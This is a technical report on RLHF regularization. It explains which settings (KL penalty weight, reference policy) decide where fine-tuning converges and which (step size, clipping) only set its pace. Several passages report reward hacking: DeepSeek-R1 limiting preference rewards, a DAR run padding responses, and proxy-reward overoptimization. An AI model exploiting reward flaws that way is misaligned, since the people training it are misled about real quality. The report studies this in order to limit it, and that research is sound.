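# Which regularization settings decide where alignment fine-tuning ends, and which only set its pace

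## What the settings are and what counts as the end of a run

Alignment fine-tuning trains a model that can already write fluently or draw competently to produce output that people prefer or that passes a check. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The model generates responses, a reward function scores them, and an optimizer shifts the model towards the responses with high scores. A penalty usually keeps the model close to a reference model, in most cases a copy from before the reinforcement learning began, because optimizing the score without limit tends to produce output that scores well but reads badly. Engineers choose the weight of this penalty, how far a single update may move the model, how long training lasts and several other settings.

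One of these settings helps define what the team is building if two runs that differ only in that setting end at different models. If the runs end at the same model but one gets there sooner, the setting affects only the compute and stability of training.

A training curve alone can mislead about whether a setting changes where a run ends or only how fast it gets there. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to separate these effects in models learning to solve mathematics problems. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the pass rate on held-out problems as compute grew, with one parameter for its ceiling and another for its steepness. Letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed early progress but raised the ceiling, so the run that looked worse at first finished higher. The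 choice of reward normalization mostly affected speed. Some results depended on the rest of the recipe. Computing the model's last layer at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 in an early version of the recipe, far outside the error margin of about 0.02, but made little difference in the final version.

These curves are good evidence that both kinds of setting exist, but weaker evidence about which model a run ends at, since two quite different models can have the same pass rate and the ceiling is extrapolated from a fit. The baseline recipe also had no penalty for moving away from a reference model. For runs that do have one, we can study the endpoint more directly, because the optimum of the objective can be written in one line.

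### The objective and its optimum

A *policy* is the model seen as a probability distribution, where π(y | x) is the probability that the model answers the prompt x with the complete response y. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that this setup is much simpler than classical reinforcement learning, because the whole response usually counts as a single action and doesn't affect which prompt comes next. The *reward* r(x, y) is a single number that scores the response y to the prompt x. It comes from either a reward model, which is a network trained to predict human preferences, or a program that checks the answer. The *reference policy* π_ref is the policy that the penalty pulls the model towards.

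The penalty needs a measure of how far apart two distributions are, and the usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(p || q) = Σ_y p(y) log( p(y) / q(y) )

KL(p || q) is zero when p and q are identical and positive otherwise. Its value depends on the order of p and q. If p is a fair coin and q is a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, KL(p || q) is about 0.51 and KL(q || p) is about 0.37.

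With these pieces, the KL-regularized objective is

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π || π_ref)

where the expectation runs over responses that the policy π generates. The coefficient β is the *penalty weight*. Because π stands first in the divergence, the penalty is an average over the policy's own responses, and it is heavy where the policy favours a response that the reference would almost never give.

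To find the policy that maximizes J, fix one prompt and drop x from the notation. Since r(y) equals β log exp(r(y)/β), the reward fits inside the logarithm of the penalty:

J(π) = −β Σ_y π(y) log( π(y) / [π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)] )

This looks like a KL divergence, except that the quantities in square brackets do not sum to one. Call their sum Z and divide by it:

π_β(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

The objective then becomes

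J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π || π_β)

Z does not depend on π, and the divergence is zero only when π equals π_β, so π_β is the unique optimum. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) uses the same identity, with τ in place of β. In *Lecture 10* of the course that accompanies the textbook, Lambert calls the optimum the reward-tilted reference. A shorter name for it is the *tilted distribution*.

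*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a longer, step-by-step derivation, which maximizes J using a Lagrange multiplier to keep the probabilities summing to one. The derivation also shows that, at the optimum, r(y) − β log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) has the same value for every response. Moving a little probability from one response to another therefore does not increase J, so a policy that climbs the objective stays there once it reaches the optimum.

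Suppose a prompt has two possible responses whose rewards differ by 1, and the reference gives the worse one 90% of the time and the better one 10%. The tilted distribution gives the better response 23% of the time with β = 1, 45% with β = 0.5, and over 99.9% with β = 0.1. The result also depends on the reference. If the reference were evenly split, β = 1 would give the better response 73% of the time. A response with zero probability under the reference stays at zero whatever its reward.

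The formula gives the best of all possible distributions, but a neural network can represent only some of them. The identity still applies in that case. *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) explains that maximizing J over the network's parameters is equivalent to minimizing the KL divergence from the network's policy to the tilted distribution π_β. The best policy the network can represent is therefore the one with the smallest divergence, though gradient training may not find it.

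### How PPO and GRPO run

No one can compute a language model's tilted distribution directly, because Z is a sum over every possible response. Training instead approaches it through many small updates, usually with one of two algorithms.

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced proximal policy optimization (PPO), a method designed for simulated robots and video games. PPO samples a batch of actions from the current policy and estimates each action's advantage, meaning how much better it turned out than expected. It then takes several passes of gradient ascent over the batch before drawing fresh samples. A clipping rule limits how much each round changes the policy. Once the probability of a good action has grown by more than a set fraction, 20% in the standard version, the objective offers no gain for raising it further. It also offers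 no gain for lowering the probability of a bad action by more than that fraction.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which keeps PPO's loop and clipping but drops the second network that PPO trains to predict rewards. GRPO samples a group of responses to the same prompt, 64 in the original experiments, and scores each response by subtracting the group's mean reward from its reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. It also puts the penalty for moving away from the reference model directly into the loss, while PPO for language models traditionally subtracts it from the reward.

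### The reference policy and the last policy

These algorithms use two earlier versions of the model, and confusing them causes most of the errors on this subject. One is the reference policy, π_ref, and the other is the *last policy*, π_t, which is the policy at the start of the current update and usually the one that generated the training samples. In the GRPO objective, the clipping rule compares the new policy with π_t, and the KL penalty compares it with π_ref. Clipping therefore concerns the size of the current update, while the penalty concerns the total distance from π_ref, which can become very large over thousands of small updates.

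The pseudocode in *DeepSeekMath* shows the difference by updating the policies at different intervals. An outer loop sets the reference to the current policy. For each new reference, an inner loop repeatedly sets the last policy to the current policy and draws new samples. Gradient updates within that inner loop change the current policy. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report on a reasoning model, gives figures from a training run. Each round of sampling produced 8,192 responses, enough for 16 updates of 512 responses each. The team replaced the reference with the latest policy every 400 updates, so the last policy changed 25 times for each change of the reference.

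The distinction is easy to miss because papers use β for both weights. In the original PPO paper, β weights the KL divergence from the last policy. Schulman and colleagues remark that its initial value is "not important in practice", because the algorithm doubles β after an update that moves the policy too far and halves it after one that moves it too little. The remark is correct for that β, but it doesn't apply to the β of RLHF, which weights the divergence from the reference. *Stabilizing Policy Optimization via Logits Convexity* (2026) still writes β for the PPO penalty, so readers of current papers can still confuse the two.

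The symbol η also has more than one meaning. In *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026), a theoretical study of the same objective, η is an inverse temperature and 1/η weights the divergence from the reference, while many optimization papers use η for step size. The term "trust region" is ambiguous too. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) uses it for the penalty towards the reference, but in the PPO literature it means a limit around the last policy.

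The control rules are also similar. According to Lambert, the first work to apply RLHF to language models used a controller that raised β when the divergence from the reference exceeded a target and lowered it when the divergence fell short, by at most 2% at a time. Lambert presents PPO's doubling and halving, which follows the same idea, as the ancestor of this rule. But the PPO target caps the movement in each update, whereas the RLHF target caps the distance accumulated over the whole run.

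In this report, β stands only for the weight on the divergence from the reference policy. The *step size*, η, sets how far one update may move from the last policy, π_t, so 1/η is the weight on the divergence from that policy. Some updates include both penalties.

### The fixed-point test

A *fixed point* of an update is a policy that the update leaves unchanged. If training converges, it converges to a fixed point, at least for the smooth updates considered here. An *endpoint setting* affects which policy training converges to. A *pace setting* affects only the speed or stability of convergence.

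The test that separates them takes two steps. Write down the policy that the update leaves unchanged, and see which settings appear in it.

Suppose each update replaces a number x with x + s(a − x). For any nonzero s, x stops changing only when it equals a, so a is an endpoint setting and s is a pace setting. After ten updates, about 35% of the initial gap to a remains if s = 0.1, and about 0.1% remains if s = 0.5.

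The test does not establish that a run will reach a fixed point. In the same example, if s is larger than 2, each update overshoots by more than the last and x never settles, even though a is still a fixed point. When x does settle, the limit is the same for every s, but the result after ten updates still depends on s. An update rule may also have several fixed points, in which case the starting point or the pace can decide which one a run reaches. The test also assumes that the update rule stays the same. If a team replaces the reference halfway through, this changes the rule, and the calculation has to include the replacement.

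Training is ordinarily stopped before it converges, often deliberately. The second reinforcement learning stage of *DeepSeek-R1* lasted 1,700 steps, but the team used rewards from preference models only in the last 400. They had found that longer training on these rewards may lead to reward hacking, in which the model raises its score by exploiting flaws in the reward. The "end of a run" can therefore mean either the limit that the updates approach or the last saved checkpoint. The fixed-point test concerns the limit and doesn't establish how closely the checkpoint resembles it.

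### The settings to sort

Ten settings come up repeatedly in reported runs. The first eight limit or direct the optimization in an obvious way. The KL estimator's role is less obvious. A program cannot sum over all possible responses, so it uses the sampled responses to estimate the divergence, with one of several formulas. Sampling noise applies to diffusion models, which make an image by removing noise over many steps and can add fresh randomness at each step when generating training samples.

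| Setting | What it controls | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty weight (β) | Strength of the pull towards the reference | 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath*; 0.001 in *DeepSeek-R1* |
| Choice of reference | The policy that the pull is towards | The model before reinforcement learning |
| Reset interval | How often the current policy replaces the reference | Every 400 steps in *DeepSeek-R1* |
| Step size (η) | How far one update may move from the last policy | KL weights (1/η) of 0.3 to 10 in tests by Schulman and colleagues |
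| Clipping range | The change in probability beyond which an update gains nothing | 0.2 in standard PPO; 10 in the first stage of *DeepSeek-R1* |
| Learning rate | Size of each change to the network's parameters | 0.000001 in *DeepSeekMath*; 0.000003 in *DeepSeek-R1* |
| Number of steps | When training stops | 10,400 for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, trained without human demonstrations |
| Reward scaling | The units in which the reward enters the objective | Division by the group's standard deviation in GRPO |
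| KL estimator | The formula that approximates the divergence from samples | The ratio of reference to current probability, minus its logarithm, minus 1, in GRPO |
| Sampling noise | Randomness in how a diffusion model generates training images | Depends on the sampler |

Few runs use all ten settings. The penalty that keeps the model close to the reference, for example, has become optional. Lambert notes that the 2026 recipes for GLM-5 and Kimi K3, two large Chinese models, leave it out, and that attention has shifted to limiting drift from the policy that generates the samples.

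## Two penalties in one update: the reference and the last policy

Each update towards the tilted distribution relies on samples from the last policy, π_t. These samples give poor estimates of the reward for responses that π_t rarely produces, so an update that moves far from π_t is partly guesswork. Many runs therefore keep the policy close to both π_t and the reference. When both limits are KL penalties, the update has an exact solution that separates each penalty's effect on the final policy.

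### A penalty on the last policy alone

A *proximal* update maximizes an objective minus a penalty for moving away from the current point. *Mirror descent* does the same with a linear approximation of the objective around that point, and it allows different measures of distance. With squared Euclidean distance, it becomes ordinary gradient descent, as Feng and Lu (2026) show in *Mirror Descent for Deterministic Optimal Control*. For probabilities, the usual choice is the KL divergence. If the reward function is fixed, the expected reward E[r] is already linear in the probabilities, so the approximation is exact and the two updates are the same.

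With a penalty on the last policy only, the update maximizes

E[r] − (1/η) KL(π || π_t)

This is the KL-regularized objective with π_t in place of π_ref and 1/η in place of β, so its solution has the same form:

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y) exp(η r(y))

The symbol ∝ means "equal up to the constant factor that makes the probabilities sum to one". *Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization* (2026), which studies this update for language models, describes it as an exponential reweighting of the previous policy.

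Each update multiplies the policy by another factor of exp(η r(y)), so after t updates from a starting policy π_0, the policy is proportional to π_0(y) exp(ηt r(y)). As t grows, probability concentrates on the responses with the highest reward. According to *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026), the expected reward after t updates falls short of the maximum by at most KL(π* || π_0)/(ηt), where π* is the starting policy restricted to the optimal responses and rescaled. The step size η affects how fast the shortfall vanishes but not the limit.

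The starting policy can affect the limit, though. Suppose π_0 = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and the rewards are 0, 2 and 2. The run ends at (0, 0.6, 0.4), because the last two responses have equal rewards and so keep their original ratio.

### Adding the reference

The update with both penalties maximizes

E[r] − β KL(π || π_ref) − (1/η) KL(π || π_t)

Writing the divergences as sums and collecting terms gives

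Σ_y π(y) [ r(y) + β log π_ref(y) + (1/η) log π_t(y) − (β + 1/η) log π(y) ]

This is again a single KL divergence in disguise. At the optimum, log π(y) equals the first three terms in the brackets divided by β + 1/η, up to a constant. Multiplying the top and bottom of that fraction by η turns the solution into

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ [ π_t(y) · π_ref(y)^(ηβ) · exp(η r(y)) ]^(1/(1+ηβ))

The tilted distribution π_β is proportional to π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β). Raised to the power ηβ, it gives exactly the second and third factors in the brackets, so

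π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1/(1+ηβ)) · π_β(y)^(ηβ/(1+ηβ))

The two exponents add up to one. Each update therefore takes a weighted geometric average of the last policy and the tilted distribution. Dividing by π_β and taking logarithms gives the rate of progress:

log( π_{t+1}(y) / π_β(y) ) = [1/(1+ηβ)] · log( π_t(y) / π_β(y) ) + c

The constant c is the same for every response, so it cancels in any comparison between two responses. Apart from c, every update multiplies the policy's log-ratio to the tilted distribution by the *contraction factor* 1/(1+ηβ).

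π_β is the only policy with full support that this update leaves unchanged, and its formula contains β, π_ref and the reward, but not η or the starting policy. By the fixed-point test, then, β and π_ref are endpoint settings and η is a pace setting when the reference is frozen. The starting policy could decide between tied responses when there was no reference penalty, but it no longer affects the limit as long as it gives some probability to every response the reference can produce.

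The last-policy penalty doesn't affect where a run ends, because its centre moves with the policy. At a fixed point the new policy equals the last one, so the divergence between them is zero, which is its minimum, and a small move in any direction barely increases the penalty. The reference stays fixed, and its penalty still pulls the policy toward it at that point. A run can therefore take very small steps, with a total penalty weight of β + 1/η that is many times larger than β, and still end at the policy that β alone determines.

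The penalty weight also affects the pace, because the contraction factor depends on the product ηβ. Halving β moves the endpoint further from the reference and slows the approach to that endpoint. As η grows without limit, the factor falls to zero and a single update reaches π_β. Real runs can't do this, because they would need accurate rewards for responses that the last policy hardly ever samples.

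### Three responses

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, with π_ref = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and rewards r = (0, 1, 2). For β = 1, multiplying the reference probabilities by exp(r) gives 0.5, 0.815 and 1.478, and dividing by their sum gives an endpoint of about (0.18, 0.29, 0.53). For β = 0.5, the multiplier is exp(2r), and the endpoint is about (0.04, 0.16, 0.80).

The log probability ratio of the third response to the first is −0.92 under the reference and 1.08 under the tilted distribution for β = 1, a gap of 2. With η = 1 the contraction factor is 1/2, so the gap falls to 1 after one update and 0.5 after two, and less than 1% of it remains after seven. With η = 0.1 the factor is 1/1.1, and closing 99% of the gap takes 49 updates. For β = 0.5, closing 99% of the gap takes 12 updates with η = 1 and 95 with η = 0.1.

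The starting policy affects the limit as little as the formula predicts. The table shows two runs with β = 1 and η = 1, one starting at the reference and the other at a policy that gives the worst response 98% of the time.

| Updates | Start at the reference | Start at (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.50, 0.30, 0.20) | (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) |
| 1 | (0.33, 0.32, 0.35) | (0.77, 0.10, 0.13) |
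| 2 | (0.25, 0.31, 0.44) | (0.46, 0.21, 0.33) |
| 3 | (0.21, 0.30, 0.49) | (0.30, 0.26, 0.44) |
| 7 | (0.18, 0.29, 0.53) | (0.19, 0.29, 0.52) |
| Limit | (0.18, 0.29, 0.53) | (0.18, 0.29, 0.53) |

After two updates the runs still look quite different, so anyone who stops there will find that the starting point and the step size matter a great deal.

### When the step size is harmless

In the calculation above, every positive η leads to the same endpoint, because 1/(1+ηβ) always lies between zero and one. This depends on the update treating the reference penalty exactly. PPO usually subtracts the penalty from the reward instead, using log-probabilities from the policy that generated the samples. For a fixed reward, an exact mirror-descent step of size s on that penalized reward multiplies the log-ratio to π_β by 1 − sβ. Each update overshoots the endpoint when s exceeds 1/β, and when s exceeds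 2/β the overshoots grow and the run never settles.

*A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria* (Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues, 2022) shows that the exact version with step size η equals the subtracted version with s = η/(1+ηβ). Because s is always below 1/β, the exact version can't overshoot.

Sokota and colleagues mainly study a harder case, two-player games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The reward for a move then depends on what the opponent does, and the opponent is learning too. They give each player both penalties and call the method *magnetic mirror descent*, with the reference as the "magnet". For a single player with a fixed reward, the method is the two-penalty update derived above. They write α for the weight called β here.

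Their convergence theorem uses a number L that measures how strongly the payoffs respond when the players change their policies. If η ≤ β/L², the players converge to the unique solution of the penalized game, and every update multiplies the divergence of the solution from the current policies by at most 1/(1+ηβ). With a fixed reward, L is zero and the limit on η disappears, as in the one-player calculation.

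For a game given by a table of payoffs, L is the largest payoff in absolute value. If L is at most 1, the theorem allows steps up to η = β. Sokota and colleagues used this largest step on small games built from positions in the board game Diplomacy, and the method converged exponentially fast, as predicted. Because the condition limits the step size, a weak penalty can require many more updates. At the largest allowed step the factor is 1/(1+β²), so reducing the divergence to 1% of its initial value takes at most 7 updates for β = 1 but up to 463 for β = 0.1.

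One of their examples is simple enough to show what happens outside the safe range. One player picks a number x to minimize, and the other picks y to maximize,

(β/2)x² + (x − 1)(y − 1) − (β/2)y²

Here L = 1 and the method uses squared Euclidean distance. Working out the update for a general step size η shows that it rotates the pair (x, y) around the solution and multiplies its distance from the solution by √(1+η²)/(1+ηβ). For β = 0.1 and η = 0.1, the distance shrinks by about 0.5% per update. For η = 0.3, it grows by about 1.4%, and the players spiral away from the same solution. The distance stops shrinking at η ≈ 0.2, twice the theorem's limit. Without a reference penalty, the factor exceeds one for every positive step size, so a stronger penalty for moving away from the last policy cannot make the players converge.

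A language model is in a game of this kind when its responses compete against each other, but not when it is trained on a fixed reward function. The distinction matters when preferences form cycles.

### Rates when one decision affects the next

The calculation for a single player also assumed that a response is one action. When an agent takes a series of actions, each action changes the situation it faces next, so the value of an earlier choice depends on how the policy acts later. Each update to the policy therefore changes the values that the next update relies on. Research on *policy mirror descent* covers this case, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that reduces the value of rewards for each step into the future.

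Lan (2021), in *Policy Mirror Descent for Reinforcement Learning*, compares training with and without a fixed penalty. With a penalty such as the KL divergence from the starting policy, and a constant step size large enough that 1 + ηβ ≥ 1/γ, a measure of the distance to the optimum shrinks by a factor of γ per update. The optimization literature calls this geometric convergence "linear". Without a penalty, Lan's bound is "sublinear". It falls only in proportion to 1/k after k updates, so halving it takes about twice as many updates. Feng and Lu find the same contrast for problems such as steering a physical system, where training converges geometrically when the penalty is present and the steps are small enough.

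Lan's condition on the step size turned out to be unnecessary for a variant of the method. Zhan, Cen and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Mirror Descent for Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, measure the distance from the last policy with a divergence derived from the penalty itself. For a KL penalty towards a reference, this is again the KL divergence. They prove geometric convergence for every η > 0, with a factor of

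1 − (1 − γ) · ηβ/(1 + ηβ)

Setting γ = 0, so that only the immediate reward counts, recovers 1/(1+ηβ). When γ = 0.9, large steps bring limited gains. Closing 99% of the gap takes 90 updates at ηβ = 1 and 44 even with an infinitely large step, because information about later rewards must propagate back through the earlier decisions.

A reference penalty changes where training ends more reliably than it changes the speed, because training without one can also be fast. The 1/k result is an upper bound that covers rewards with arbitrarily small differences. *On the Convergence of Policy in Unregularized Policy Mirror Descent* (2022) finds that with constant steps, convergence is sublinear at first and becomes geometric later. In the three-response example, once the best response dominates, each update without a reference penalty multiplies the remaining shortfall by about exp(−η). *Optimal Convergence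 Rate for Exact Policy Mirror Descent* (2023) describes how to get geometric convergence from the start, by adapting the step size to the current policy or increasing it geometrically.

A reference penalty can affect the pace of training without affecting where it ends, if the penalty's weight changes during training. In another of Lan's methods, the penalty pulls towards the starting policy but its weight falls to zero, and the run converges geometrically to the optimum of the reward alone. However, this fast convergence may be due mostly to the growing step sizes that accompany such a schedule. In the toy experiments of *On the Convergence of Policy in Unregularized Policy Mirror Descent*, runs with regularization did worse than runs without it when the steps grew equally fast.

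All these rates assume exact rewards and exact maximization. For errors of limited size, Zhan and colleagues prove that a run converges at the same rate until it reaches an error floor. Let ε_r be the largest error in the estimated rewards and ε_o the shortfall in solving each update. For γ = 0 and a KL penalty, their bound on the remaining error in the policy, measured as the sum of absolute differences in probability, becomes

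(2ε_r + ε_o)/β + √( 2ηε_o / (1 + ηβ) )

An error in the reward has a larger effect when β is small, as expected for a policy proportional to π_ref exp(r/β). The step size η appears only in the second term, which vanishes if each update reaches its exact maximum. A neural network trained with a few gradient steps per batch does not reach it, so η could affect where a real run settles. The formula is an upper bound, so it allows this effect but does not prove that it occurs.

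### A balance that moves the endpoint

He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, put both penalties into language-model training explicitly. They argue that PPO with a reference penalty confines the policy to the overlap of two regions, one around the reference and one around the last policy, and that this overlap shrinks as training moves the last policy away from the reference. Their alternative gives the two penalties a shared budget. Write B for the total weight, for which the paper uses β. A share α of B goes to the divergence from the reference and the remaining 1 − α to the divergence from the last policy:

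E[A] − B [ α KL(π || π_ref) + (1 − α) KL(π || π_t) ]

A is the advantage, here measured against the average reward that the last policy earns on the same prompt. The exact solution of one update is

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^α · π_t(y)^(1−α) · exp(A(y)/B)

Their algorithm, Dual-regularized Advantage Regression (DAR), samples responses from the last policy and trains the model to imitate them, with larger weights on responses that this formula favours.

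He and colleagues present α as the trade-off between stability and closeness to the reference. They don't state the fixed point, but it follows from their formula. Setting π_{t+1} = π_t = π and moving the power of π to the left gives π^α ∝ π_ref^α exp(A/B), and therefore

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp( A(y) / (αB) )

Subtracting the average reward has no effect here because the average is the same for every response to the prompt. The endpoint is the tilted distribution for a penalty weight of β = αB. With 1/η = (1 − α)B, the contraction factor is 1 − α. So α changes both the endpoint and the pace, and lowering it to give stability more weight also weakens the pull towards the reference.

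The same formula shows how runs with different values of α would develop. At the first update the last policy is still the reference, so the two powers combine and the result is π_ref exp(A/B) for every α. For B = 0.05, the value in most of the DAR experiments, the multiplier on the reward starts at 20. It then levels off at 40 for α = 0.5 and at 200 for α = 0.1, while for α = 0 it grows by 20 at every update without limit. A lower α therefore never slows a run's pursuit of reward, and it lets the run go further.

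The reported experiments fit this derivation. With B fixed at 0.05, lowering α steadily raised both performance and response length. At α = 0, with no reference penalty, the model began to exploit the reward with needlessly long responses, and 8% of them lacked an end-of-response marker. Testing the balance without moving the endpoint would require holding αB constant, for example by comparing α = 0.1 and B = 0.05 with α = 0.5 and B = 0.01.

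The derivation also weakens the argument about overlapping regions, because the region around the last policy moves with each policy update. Only the reference penalty remains once a run has converged.

### How much a weaker reference penalty could explain

To show the benefit of two KL penalties, He and colleagues compared standard PPO with two modified versions at training a model to give helpful answers. They used each method to train Qwen2-7B, an open-weight language model. Dual-PPO replaces PPO's clipping with the penalty on the last policy, and Dual-PPO-Clip uses both. The larger Qwen2-72B-Instruct judged 1,000 test responses from each trained model. The table gives the results next to the two penalty weights, which are computed from the reported α and B.

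| | PPO | Dual-PPO | Dual-PPO-Clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on the reference (β) | 0.03 | 0.006 | 0.009 |
| Weight on the last policy (1/η) | none | 0.014 | 0.001 |
| Clipping range | 0.2 | none | 0.2 |
| Mean reward | 9.070 | 9.522 | 9.581 |
| Wins against the starting model | 80.87% | 88.40% | 90.37% |
| Wins against PPO | – | 58.52% | 60.39% |

He and colleagues attribute the gains to combining the penalties. But the reference penalty in the dual versions was also three to five times weaker, and a weaker penalty raises the reward at the optimum by construction. In this set-up, the model that supplied the training reward was also the judge in the table, so the mean reward is the proxy reward, and the win rates come from the same model.

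The weaker penalty could account for the whole gain in reward if Dual-PPO ended further from the reference than PPO did, and a rough calculation shows how much further it would have to be. Suppose each method had reached the optimum of its own objective, with rewards in their original units. Each policy would then score at least as well on its own objective as the other policy does, so the gain in reward would lie between 0.006 and 0.03 times the increase in KL divergence from the reference. A gain of 0.452 therefore corresponds to an increase of 15 to 75 nats, the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms. This is roughly 0.06 to 0.3 nats per token for a response of the maximum length, 256 tokens. Neither run is likely to have converged fully, so the range is only a check on plausibility.

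The settings of Dual-PPO-Clip support the same conclusion. Its weight on the last policy was only 0.001, and it kept PPO's clipping, so it was close to ordinary PPO with a weaker reference penalty, yet it had the best results. The optimizer settings also differed. PPO made four passes over each batch at a learning rate of 0.000001, while both dual versions made one pass at 0.000003.

Some evidence suggests that the penalty weight alone doesn't explain the results. Dual-PPO-Clip scored slightly higher than Dual-PPO despite its larger reference weight. The search for PPO's settings included weights of 0.01 and 0.02, yet He and colleagues chose 0.03 and describe PPO as sensitive to its settings. Perhaps PPO became unstable at lower weights, and the changes in the dual versions made those weights usable. In that case, a pace setting would have helped indirectly by making a different endpoint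 reachable. The experiment can't show whether this happened, because the search for PPO never went as low as 0.009 or 0.006.

Comparing rewards at equal distance from the reference would be a better test, and He and colleagues plot reward against KL divergence. But for DAR, they measure divergence from the same α-weighted mixture of the reference and the last policy that the algorithm uses in its penalty. Near the end of a run, the policy is close to the last policy, so for α = 0.1 this measure is at most about a tenth of the divergence from the reference. A DAR policy 50 nats from the reference would be plotted at 5 nats or less, while the competing methods can only be measured from the reference. If the Dual-PPO curves use the same kind of measure, they have the same problem.

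The strongest evidence for DAR itself comes from a separate experiment on HelpSteer2, a dataset for training helpful responses. He and colleagues gave DAR a reference weight of 0.25 (α = 0.5, B = 0.5) and GRPO a weight of 0.03. Both methods normalize the advantages, so the weights are roughly comparable, although the details of reward scaling matter. DAR still scored 8.54 on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation, against 8.43 for GRPO and 8.33 for the starting model, and a weaker reference penalty can't explain that lead. DAR's responses averaged 1,358 in length, close to the starting model's 1,340, while GRPO's grew to 1,559.

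The original PPO penalty uses KL(π_t || π), with the last policy first, while DAR and Dual-PPO use KL(π || π_t). Both reach their minimum of zero when π equals π_t, so swapping them leaves the fixed point unchanged. When He and colleagues made this swap in Dual-PPO, using three random seeds, training became steadier but consistently finished at a lower reward. Unless the approximate updates shifted the endpoint, the steadier runs probably stopped before they had caught up.

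## How stopping early makes the pace settings count

With a frozen reference, a run that stops before it converges ends between its starting policy and π_β, and the step size helps determine where. If the run starts at the reference, as most do, the exact update with both penalties gives precisely the policy it stops at.

### The effective penalty weight

Each exact update multiplies the policy's log-ratio to π_β by 1/(1+ηβ). At the start the policy is the reference, and log(π_ref/π_β) equals −r/β plus a constant. After T updates, then,

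log( π_T(y) / π_β(y) ) = −(1+ηβ)^(−T) · r(y)/β + c

Adding log(π_β/π_ref), which is r/β plus a constant, gives the distance from the reference:

log( π_T(y) / π_ref(y) ) = [1 − (1+ηβ)^(−T)] · r(y)/β + c

So π_T is itself a tilted distribution. It is the one that a run would converge to with a penalty weight of

β_eff = β / (1 − (1+ηβ)^(−T))

This is the *effective penalty weight* of the stopped run. It starts at infinity, when the policy is still the reference, and falls towards β. Without a penalty, the policy after T updates is proportional to π_ref(y) exp(ηT r(y)), so β_eff = 1/(ηT). The formula gives the same value in the limit as β goes to zero. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that an objective with β = 0 does not refer to the base model. Only the starting point and the stopping time then tie the result to the reference.

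With β = 1, η = 0.1 and T = 10, the effective weight is about 1.63. A run without a penalty reaches the same weight after about six updates. In the three-response example, both runs at those points give the responses probabilities of about (0.29, 0.32, 0.39), while the limit for β = 1 is (0.18, 0.29, 0.53). The table shows the effective weight for η = 0.1 and several penalties.

| Updates | β = 0 | β = 0.01 | β = 0.1 | β = 1 |
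|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.06 | 1.63 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.010 | 0.016 | 0.10 | 1.00 |

After 10 updates, the runs with β = 0, 0.01 and 0.1 are almost indistinguishable, although their limits are very different. Which settings matter depends on the product ηβT, where η is the step size and T is the number of updates. When ηβT is far below one, the effective weight is close to 1/(ηT), so the step size and the number of updates determine the policy and β has little effect. When ηβT is far above one, the effective weight is close to β.

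Under exact steps, every run therefore passes through the same tilted distributions in order of falling weight, whether a penalty or early stopping limits it. The penalty slows the run and sets the point it cannot pass until someone replaces the reference.

### Proxy and gold reward along the path

Teams limit how far a run goes mainly because the reward is an imperfect measure of quality. Training optimizes a *proxy reward*, and researchers check the result with a better measure, the *gold reward*. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (2024) derives closed forms for the KL divergence and the true reward as functions of the penalty weight, for a policy that is a table of probabilities. As 1/β_eff grows, the expected gold reward changes at a rate equal to the covariance between gold and proxy reward over the current policy's responses. The expected gold reward rises as long as responses with higher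 proxy reward tend to be better, and it peaks when the covariance reaches zero.

Suppose the three responses have proxy rewards of 0, 1 and 2 but gold rewards of 0, 1 and 0.5, so the proxy overrates the third. The expected gold reward is 0.40 at the reference, peaks at 0.57 when the effective weight is 0.67, and falls to 0.50 as the weight goes to zero. A run with η = 0.1 and no penalty passes the peak after 15 updates, while a run with β = 0.67 converges to it.

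Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this rise and fall in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements cost too much for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the gold model's labels for 100,000 pairs of responses. They then trained a policy against each proxy with PPO and tracked the policy's gold reward as it moved away from the starting model.

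With d = √KL(π || π_ref), the gain in gold reward closely followed

R(d) = d (a − c log d)

where a and c are fitted constants. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at d = exp(a/c − 1). By the same formula, the whole gain is gone at d = exp(a/c), where the KL divergence is e², or about 7.4, times its value at the peak. Larger proxy models had a smaller c, so their gold reward peaked later and higher.

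In one set of runs, Gao and colleagues varied the KL penalty. They found that the gold reward depended only on the KL divergence a run had reached, whatever its penalty, as expected if all runs share a path. Runs with stronger penalties levelled off sooner, but on the same curve of gold reward against KL. Gao and colleagues compare this effect to early stopping, but warn that the result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters.

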